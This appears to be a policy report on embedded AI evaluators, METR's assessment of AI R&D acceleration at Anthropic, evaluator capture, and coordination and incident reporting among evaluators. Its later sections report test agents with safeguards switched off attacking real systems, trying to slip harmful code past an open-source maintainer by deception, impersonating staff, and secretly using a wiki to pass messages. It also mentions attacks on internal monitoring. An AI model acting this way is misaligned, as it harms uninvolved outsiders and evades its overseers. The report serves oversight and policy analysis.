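On 5 November METR published the most ambitious result of embedded access so far. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI development at the company. The answer bears on forecasts of recursive self-improvement, but outsiders can't measure unreleased models or the research that produced them.

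The project ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

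The public estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty, because the result also depends on the method of comparison. METR's alternative methods gave estimates from 1.1, or hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

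METR combined this analysis with the private evidence and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because agents did poorly on open-ended research in the shadow evaluations. The summary of the story by AP (2026) omitted this restriction and described Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

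METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but was much less sure about this. On the simplest reading, the company would have progressed at 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution, and AI raised that to 2 times, a factor of about 1.7. So even if METR's central estimates are right, they don't mean that AI alone has doubled the pace of research. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's share.

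The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt as having expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and says METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one either. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased the result.

### What readers can check after the redactions

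METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, since data showing which research methods work best would be useful to a competitor and could accelerate the AI race.

Readers can still check part of the benchmark estimate, because scores for released models are public and anyone can fit a trend to them. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone would support a different account, with one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. He thinks the scores of newer internal models rule this out. METR's analysis shows those scores, but outsiders can't run the models to confirm them.

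METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see which conclusions depend on undisclosed information. For example, METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. It may be the most important one for anyone forecasting the next two years, and it is one of the hardest to check.

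Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its private case is stronger than its public one. METR itself is more cautious, writing that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Another expert with the same documents might therefore have reached a different estimate. Readers have to treat the result as the judgement of well-informed evaluators, which is much stronger evidence than a company's word but weaker than an analysis they could repeat.

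If Anthropic's pace of progress really has doubled, its future releases should stay well above the old trend on benchmarks that other organisations run. That would support the estimate, but it wouldn't show how much of the acceleration came from AI.

For this assessment, Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information, not just information in the narrow categories set out in its October announcement. This is probably because the work began two months before the announcement. METR's next assessment should show whether the new terms let it publish more. They might not make much difference, because the categories include model architecture, and Anthropic has described information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive.

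In the Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. The comparison is imperfect because the two projects addressed different questions. But deeper access will tend to produce evidence that is harder to publish, since a company has the most reason to protect the documents that reveal the most about how it builds its models.

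### The dispute over the August risk report

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models and lets METR read private versions. In the public report of August 2026, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded a factor of 2.

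Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's wording was literally consistent with its central estimate, and METR's later finding doesn't prove the wording false, since METR attributes part of the acceleration to causes other than AI. But the public version left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was about it. Only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed this, which makes it the clearest example so far of something outside tests could not have found.

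The line mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the investigation, went further and wrote that the models appeared to have crossed it.

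Five days later, Anthropic gave its closest thing to a public answer in an amended filing for its planned share sale. The company said it had met the threshold, and that it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic therefore accepted that the threshold now applied, but did not accept METR's suggestion that the July models might already have reached it.

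### Effects on the companies' decisions

The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that METR influenced the announcement about the threshold. Anthropic had access to the same data and may already have been reconsidering. The filing also concerned a company that wanted to sell shares, and investors may welcome evidence of faster progress even when it alarms safety researchers. The episode is therefore a weaker test of METR's influence than if the finding had threatened Anthropic's business.

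There is better evidence that evaluators have changed documents and safeguards. Anthropic fixed weaknesses after Rein's three weeks there, and an earlier review had led it to revise a risk report. METR (2026) agreed with the company's February report that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

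METR expected Anthropic to change the public report in response. It published its original review alongside an updated one so that readers could see what it had thought of the report before the changes. Otherwise, the public might have seen only a revised report and a favourable review, with no way to know that the first version had been unconvincing.

Evaluators have found similar problems at OpenAI. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, as METR's *Updates* reported in October. OpenAI has since preliminarily agreed to another exercise, which suggests that it found the work useful or at least acceptable.

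None of these published accounts describes a company delaying a model, stopping a training run or withdrawing an agent from internal use because of an embedded evaluator's findings. The evaluators may not have found anything that called for such a step, since METR judged the immediate risk to be low in both of its reviews. But without an example, nobody yet knows what Anthropic or OpenAI would do if a finding were expensive to act on.

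### Oversight or borrowed credibility

Gyges, writing in September before Anthropic had announced its terms, argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on the company because it has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those companies' staff. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audit. He thinks presenting such an evaluator as a check looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

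The November assessment answers part of this concern. In it, METR criticised Anthropic's public statements and told readers that the company had withheld most of the best evidence. An organisation that existed to lend Anthropic credibility would be unlikely to do either. METR also isn't short of money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But two and a half people is a small team for judging a whole frontier developer's research, and hiring more experts takes time even with funding. One critical report also can't show that friendships never affect which questions METR asks or how it words its doubts.

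The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. Anthropic made a significant concession when it agreed to give up its veto over METR's publications, but METR still needs the company's consent to stay.

Critics of OpenAI's pilot are mostly concerned that it falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz shares the criticism but hopes the pilot will lead to something stronger. Transluce and OpenAI do intend to follow it in early 2027 with a more complete assessment and broader access, though they haven't settled the details.

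The security risks of deep access extend to the evaluators' own systems. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, attackers stole a key to an API for public models, and in the other they systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets would be a more attractive target than one that tests public models, so this problem will grow if embedding succeeds.

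Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face may become one of Anthropic's evaluators, so it has an interest in the question, but the November assessment supports her argument. METR had the access and the expertise, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat its analysis without the redacted data. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress, unlike an evaluator, wouldn't need Anthropic's permission, and legislators could see the full assessment without giving it to the company's competitors.

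## How a growing number of evaluators can coordinate

By mid-November 2026, OpenAI alone had agreements with four embedded evaluators, each with its own questions and its own limits on publication. Academic groups, commercial testers and government institutes were testing many of the same models from outside. In their October report, Chen, Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues ask how a growing number of evaluators could coordinate. Without coordination, the public can get a distorted picture of an agent even if each evaluator does careful work.

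### What goes wrong without coordination

Evaluators often repeat one another's tests but can't use one another's results. Repeating tests is useful in principle because scores vary so much from run to run. Two groups that each make 100 attempts at a task could pool them and cut the standard error, the usual measure of chance variation, by 29%. But pooling only works if both groups used the same model, scaffold, limits and grading. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard found that published results often don't even use the same scaffold.

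Some risks get little attention from anyone. All four of OpenAI's agreements concern the alignment or inner workings of its models, and the one with Apollo Research also covers monitoring. None is mainly about security controls and permissions, although GovAI's researchers made these one of their three priorities. No outside body decides what the agreements should cover together.

A developer that chooses its evaluators can also exploit honest disagreement among them. Suppose an agent has a serious problem, and three evaluators each have an independent 30% chance of missing it. A developer that hires all three and publishes only the most favourable report has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of publishing one that misses the problem. Dave and colleagues cite a similar case from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. Meta privately tested 27 variants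 there before it released Llama 4. In simulations by other researchers, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points.

Even a published finding may not reach anyone who can act on it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies from the previous ten years on benchmark flaws such as poor documentation, contamination and gaming. A customer or regulator who wanted to know about the flaws of one particular benchmark would still have had to search the literature.

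### A simulation of the evaluation market

Dave and colleagues built a simulation of the AI industry to see which of these problems matter most, since nobody can rerun the real industry under different rules. It has six kinds of actor: developers, evaluators, customers, regulators, funders and the media. Evaluation results affect these actors along three pathways. On the development pathway, developers see scores and change what they train for. On the market pathway, scores and news coverage influence which models customers adopt and which developers get investment. On the regulatory pathway, a regulator responds to results and incidents with measures that range from advice to sanctions.

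The simulation runs for 40 rounds of about a month each, with six invented developers and 51 groups of customers. Each developer has a true level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work, which no actor can see. In every round, developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product, the evaluator publishes scores, and the other actors respond. In one version all decisions follow fixed rules, while in the other language models play the developers, the regulator and the funders. Because the researchers know the true abilities, they can measure the gap between a model's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match the benchmark.

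To simulate evaluator capture, they turned the evaluator into a company that collects fees from developers and money from investors. A developer can pay to submit several versions of a model and keep the best score, and paying developers get early information about how new benchmarks will be scored. If scores vary by chance with standard deviation σ, the best of N submissions beats the average by roughly

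σ√(2 ln N)

For ten submissions, this approximation gives 2.1 standard deviations. It overestimates the effect when there are few submissions. The exact figure for normally distributed scores is about 1.5, which is still a large gain from luck.

The two versions of the simulation gave conflicting results on how capture affects competition. Dave and colleagues measured market concentration with an index that sums the squares of the companies' market shares, so a monopoly scores 1. In 30 runs with fixed rules, capture raised the index by 0.041 on average, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance (p ≈ 0.20). When language models made the decisions, capture lowered the index by 0.029, but this was based on only two pairs of runs. In both pairs, capture also slightly widened the gap between scores and satisfaction. One developer, Apex, gained an average of 8 percentage points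 of market share while spending a smaller share of its budget on safety.

The simulation provides very little evidence about real evaluators. The wider gap follows almost directly from the set-up, because keeping the best of several scores raises published scores without making any model better. The researchers also removed the usual delay before scores affect developers and made early information valuable enough for its effect to stand out from chance, so the sizes of the effects mean nothing outside the simulation. The simulation also leaves out the kind of capture that worries critics of embedded evaluation, in which an evaluator softens a finding to keep a customer. It has only one evaluator, so it can't show what happens when developers choose between several.

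A simulation like this can offer only a hypothesis and the conditions it depends on. Dave and colleagues present it that way, and their main study is a better example than the one on capture. They compared public benchmarks with ones whose questions and scoring weights stay secret, a common defence against developers who train for the test. With language models making the decisions, secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three, in all ten runs. In fifty runs with fixed rules, the direction was the same for 12 of the 13.

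One of the three was a clinical benchmark. Its secret version gave less weight to medical knowledge and more to general reasoning, at which the developers were stronger, so scores rose although the models were no more useful to doctors. The researchers chose those weights themselves, so the result doesn't show that any real benchmark has this fault, but maintainers of a secret benchmark can check for it by testing whether the hidden questions reward the same abilities as the public ones.

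### Shared software and joint tests

The simplest way to make results comparable is for evaluators to use the same software. A shared harness such as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's standardizes the task set-up and cost accounting, so a second group can add a model without repeating the first group's work. But any mistake in the harness affects everyone who uses it. The official τ-bench scaffold that showed agents real test tasks would have misled anyone who adopted it, and agreement between two groups using it would not have been evidence that their results were right.

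A shared log format lets one group run its cheating detector on another group's runs without rewriting the detector, but the format can't supply information missing from the logs. If a developer withholds a model's reasoning, as happened when AISI tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, a shared format will only make the omission easier to spot.

Companies that build agents also often have tests that work only with the toolkit they used to build the agent. A shop that moves its refund agent from the LangChain toolkit to CrewAI may have to rewrite its tests. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, propose a common interface to prevent this. The agent reports its answer to the user, its tool calls and whatever background information is safe to give an evaluator, in a standard form. The shop could then use the same test on both versions to check that the agent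 looked up an order before refunding it.

Wattamwar and colleagues have written adapters for four toolkits, but they call the protocol a work in progress and defer the experiments that might justify adopting it. The protocol also relies on the agent's own software to report what the agent did. That is good enough for a company testing its own product, but an outside evaluator would also want records from the environment, because an adapter could omit tool calls, either through a bug or by design.

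National AI institutes have also run tests together. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third and largest of these, with participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. France and Kenya wrote new tasks, several countries translated the material, and people in each country checked language models' grades in their own languages. Few institutes could have found speakers of Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili on their own.

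The two grading models disagreed with human checkers about 23% and 28% of the time, and were too lenient in most languages. Agents also behaved less safely than chatbots had in an earlier exercise. The agents' highest pass rate in any language was about 57%, compared with about 99% for the chatbots, although the two exercises also used different models and topics.

In the part on cybersecurity, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran two benchmarks with identical settings. Each then varied different settings, and five participants shared the reading of the logs. They found faults in the virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks that agents failed, so the scores may have been too low. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped the two models tested. AISI warned that this result might not hold for stronger models, and it did not hold in AISI's July 2026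 study, where some cybersecurity tasks needed at least 10 million tokens. An institute that had adopted the 2.5 million limit as a standard would have underestimated those models.

The exercise was about methods more than models, and the participants published their results under labels such as "Model A". That probably made cooperation easier, but a customer or regulator can't act on a finding about an unnamed model. AISI's list of participants also doesn't include the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

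### Publishing results and reporting flaws

Evaluators can also coordinate without working together, by publishing results where others can find them. The public logs behind the SWE-bench leaderboard let outsiders check how far a leak had affected its scores. But a public leaderboard contains only what people submit to it. Readers of Chatbot Arena saw the version of Llama 4 that Meta chose to show them, but not the private tests that preceded it. A leaderboard could prevent this by listing every submission, including withdrawn ones, when it publishes a developer's score.

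Readers also need to know whether the benchmark itself is any good. In an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Elliot Stewart announced Benchmark Reviews, in which Epoch AI audits benchmarks and publishes the verdicts in one place. Its search page separates benchmarks that reviewers verified from those they found flawed or lacked the information to judge. Someone who sees an impressive score could check there first instead of searching for the right paper.

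Epoch AI publishes its own benchmarks, so it must either review them itself or leave them out. Verdicts can also go out of date as models improve. GPT-6 Astra, for example, found a creative way to break Epoch's board game benchmark, according to the newsletter that announced the reviews. Reviewers would therefore need to state which models a benchmark was sound for and when they reviewed it.

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw privately tells the people who can fix it, then publishes after they have had time to respond. This is easy when one team is responsible, as when readers reported the mistake in the Princeton group's reliability formula. A flaw in an agent is harder to report, since it could come from the model, the scaffold or a website the agent used.

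Transluce's *Incident Investigations* publishes cases of odd or unwanted agent behaviour on the public internet. In an October post, volunteers reported that agents running on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models had tried to get around website restrictions during public benchmark runs. They did not establish that any attempt had succeeded. In another case published the same day, they could not warn anyone because they didn't know which model was involved or who was operating it.

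Even when everyone involved in an incident is known, they may have to pool their information to explain it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) looks for possible explanations in an agent's tools, written reasoning and training. An evaluator has the record of tool calls, but often only the developer has the full reasoning and the training history. The owner of an affected website may have only the site's own records.

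### When an evaluation harms outsiders

These gaps matter most when the agents being tested affect people who never agreed to take part. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) notes that other AI companies have reported worrying incidents since the break-in at Hugging Face. Several happened during testing by an outside organisation.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident at the institute. In July 2026, AISI ran 122 tests in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, as testers often do to measure a model's full ability. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One of these runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and made up about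 a fifth of that model's 43 runs. That share is a poor guide to other settings, partly because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

The maintainers of an open-source project were the people most directly affected. An agent tried to add harmful code to the project and deceive a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages to other people. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

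The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI then informed GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users the agents had contacted and to remove what the agents had left behind. AISI also contacted other affected parties, has been investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI, and planned an independent review by METR.

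AISI now requires staff to justify giving agents internet access. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task is solvable as intended. It is also searching past evaluations for similar behaviour. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI would review its procedures for third-party tests, including how it handles requests for internet access.

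Another set of incidents shows more clearly what coordination could add. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed at least one incident involving Irregular, a company that tests models' cybersecurity skills, according to The Record. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that left its models with internet access after they had been told they had none. The models compromised real organisations in three incidents, and harmful software that one model published ran on 15 real systems.

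In OpenAI's case, a model compromised a website that had the same name as the target in one of Irregular's exercises. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff had invented a company name for the exercise and missed a little-known real domain in their initial review. Each developer could investigate its own models' runs, but only Irregular was well placed to notice a pattern across its customers. If evaluators reported such mistakes to a shared register, a developer could check its own tests as soon as another developer's went wrong.

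In October, agents targeted Epoch AI, which itself evaluates AI. Epoch's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports three events during an alignment evaluation involving another firm, Trajectory Labs. The agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff, but they accessed no private data. AISI's lessons had been public for about two months by then, but that had not been enough to stop other evaluators' test agents from reaching outsiders, and no rule required those evaluators to adopt the lessons.

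How soon the public hears about an incident also depends on the organization that caused it. AISI had published its account by 6 August, nine days after the alert. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks after its agents had taken over a German wiki to exchange messages. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), lists disclosure standards among the questions still open. It also rates three of the summer's incidents, including AISI's, at Level 2 on IST's own scale for loss of control. A shared scale like this could settle which incidents organizations must report, and how quickly.

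A useful reporting rule would be fairly short. It would name a contact at every evaluator and developer, set a deadline for warning affected outsiders, and require a brief report to other evaluators who use a similar set-up. The report could leave out details that would help an attacker. The outsiders should hear first, because they have no contract with anyone involved and may still have harmful files on their computers.

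### Who should do the coordinating

A voluntary forum, an accrediting body and a government agency could each do part of this work. They differ mainly in what they can do when a company refuses to cooperate.

| Problem | Voluntary forum | Accrediting body | Government coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated tests | Members can share plans, if their contracts allow it | Has little influence | Can divide up the tests it funds or orders |
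| Neglected risks | Can point out gaps | Can require expertise in certain risks | Can pay for the missing tests or make them compulsory |
| Results that can't be compared | Can agree on formats quickly | Can make good reporting a condition of approval | Can require common settings, but may be slow to update them |
| Lenient evaluators | Members can refuse bad terms, but developers can hire non-members | Can withdraw approval, but developers can choose among approved evaluators | Can choose the evaluator itself |
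| Findings that reach no one | Can publish warnings | Can require evaluators to report to it | Can order a company to act, if the law allows |

The AI Evaluator Forum comes closest to the voluntary model, and several evaluators already use its standard terms. A forum works well for technical standards such as log formats, because members benefit from adopting them and can revise them as agents change. It does much less to stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator, since the strictest members would lose the work to an evaluator outside the forum.

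California's planned system for designating verification organisations is closer to accreditation. A minimum standard would exclude the worst evaluators, but developers could still pick the most accommodating of the rest. Dave and colleagues compare evaluator capture to the position of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies issuing securities paid for the ratings. US regulators had officially recognised the main agencies, so recognition alone did not solve the problem.

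Only a government can compel a developer to take part. But the recent American example is discouraging, because the White House chose not to publish its testing framework, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks noted in *AISN #79* (2026). Some secrecy about tests of dangerous abilities is reasonable, but independent evaluators need to know what the government tests to make their results comparable with its own or to look for risks it has neglected.

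A government agency that runs its own tests can also cause incidents, as AISI did, and then has to investigate itself. AISI's decision to involve METR was a sensible response to this conflict of interest. In many countries, the law separates the body that investigates aviation accidents from the one that regulates airlines. AI evaluation could do something similar by giving incident reports to a body that runs no tests.

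The best arrangement is probably part voluntary and part compulsory. Evaluators can agree on formats now, without a law. Reporting harm to outsiders should be compulsory, because the organisation that caused the harm has the strongest reason to keep quiet. A public body should choose the evaluators for any compulsory tests, for the same reason that a levy is a better way to fund those tests. Accreditation is the least urgent, since an accrediting body would first need agreed standards to judge evaluators against.

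### Common standards and different methods

The more closely evaluators agree on a method, the more likely they are to make the same mistakes. In the example of three evaluators who each have a 30% chance of missing a serious problem, the chance that all three miss it is only 2.7% if their errors are independent. If they all use the same tasks and grading model, that chance could rise towards 30%. Three matching reports would then look like strong confirmation, even though the second and third added almost no evidence to the first.

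Using different methods can also show how uncertain a result is. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method of comparison, and requiring a single method would have hidden this. A standard set of benchmarks would create another problem, because every developer would train for it. In Dave and colleagues' simulation, changing the set of benchmarks changed which scores misled customers, and they concluded that no set is neutral.

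But variety also makes results harder to compare. If every evaluator uses its own tasks, settings and definitions, readers can't tell whether a disagreement between two of them comes from the agent, the test or chance, and a developer can quote whichever result it prefers. The benefit of independent errors also depends on all the evaluators publishing their results. With three different evaluators, a developer that publishes only the best report still has a 66% chance of looking safe, but requiring all three to publish reduces that to 2.7%.

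Evaluators should therefore standardise what they record and disclose before they standardise how they test. They can report logs, token limits, scaffold versions and the number of attempts in a common format while still choosing their own tasks. A small shared set of tasks would also help, as long as it isn't the whole evaluation. In the institutes' cybersecurity exercise, which worked roughly this way, everyone began with the same two benchmarks and the same settings, which showed whether their systems gave matching results. Each institute then changed something different.
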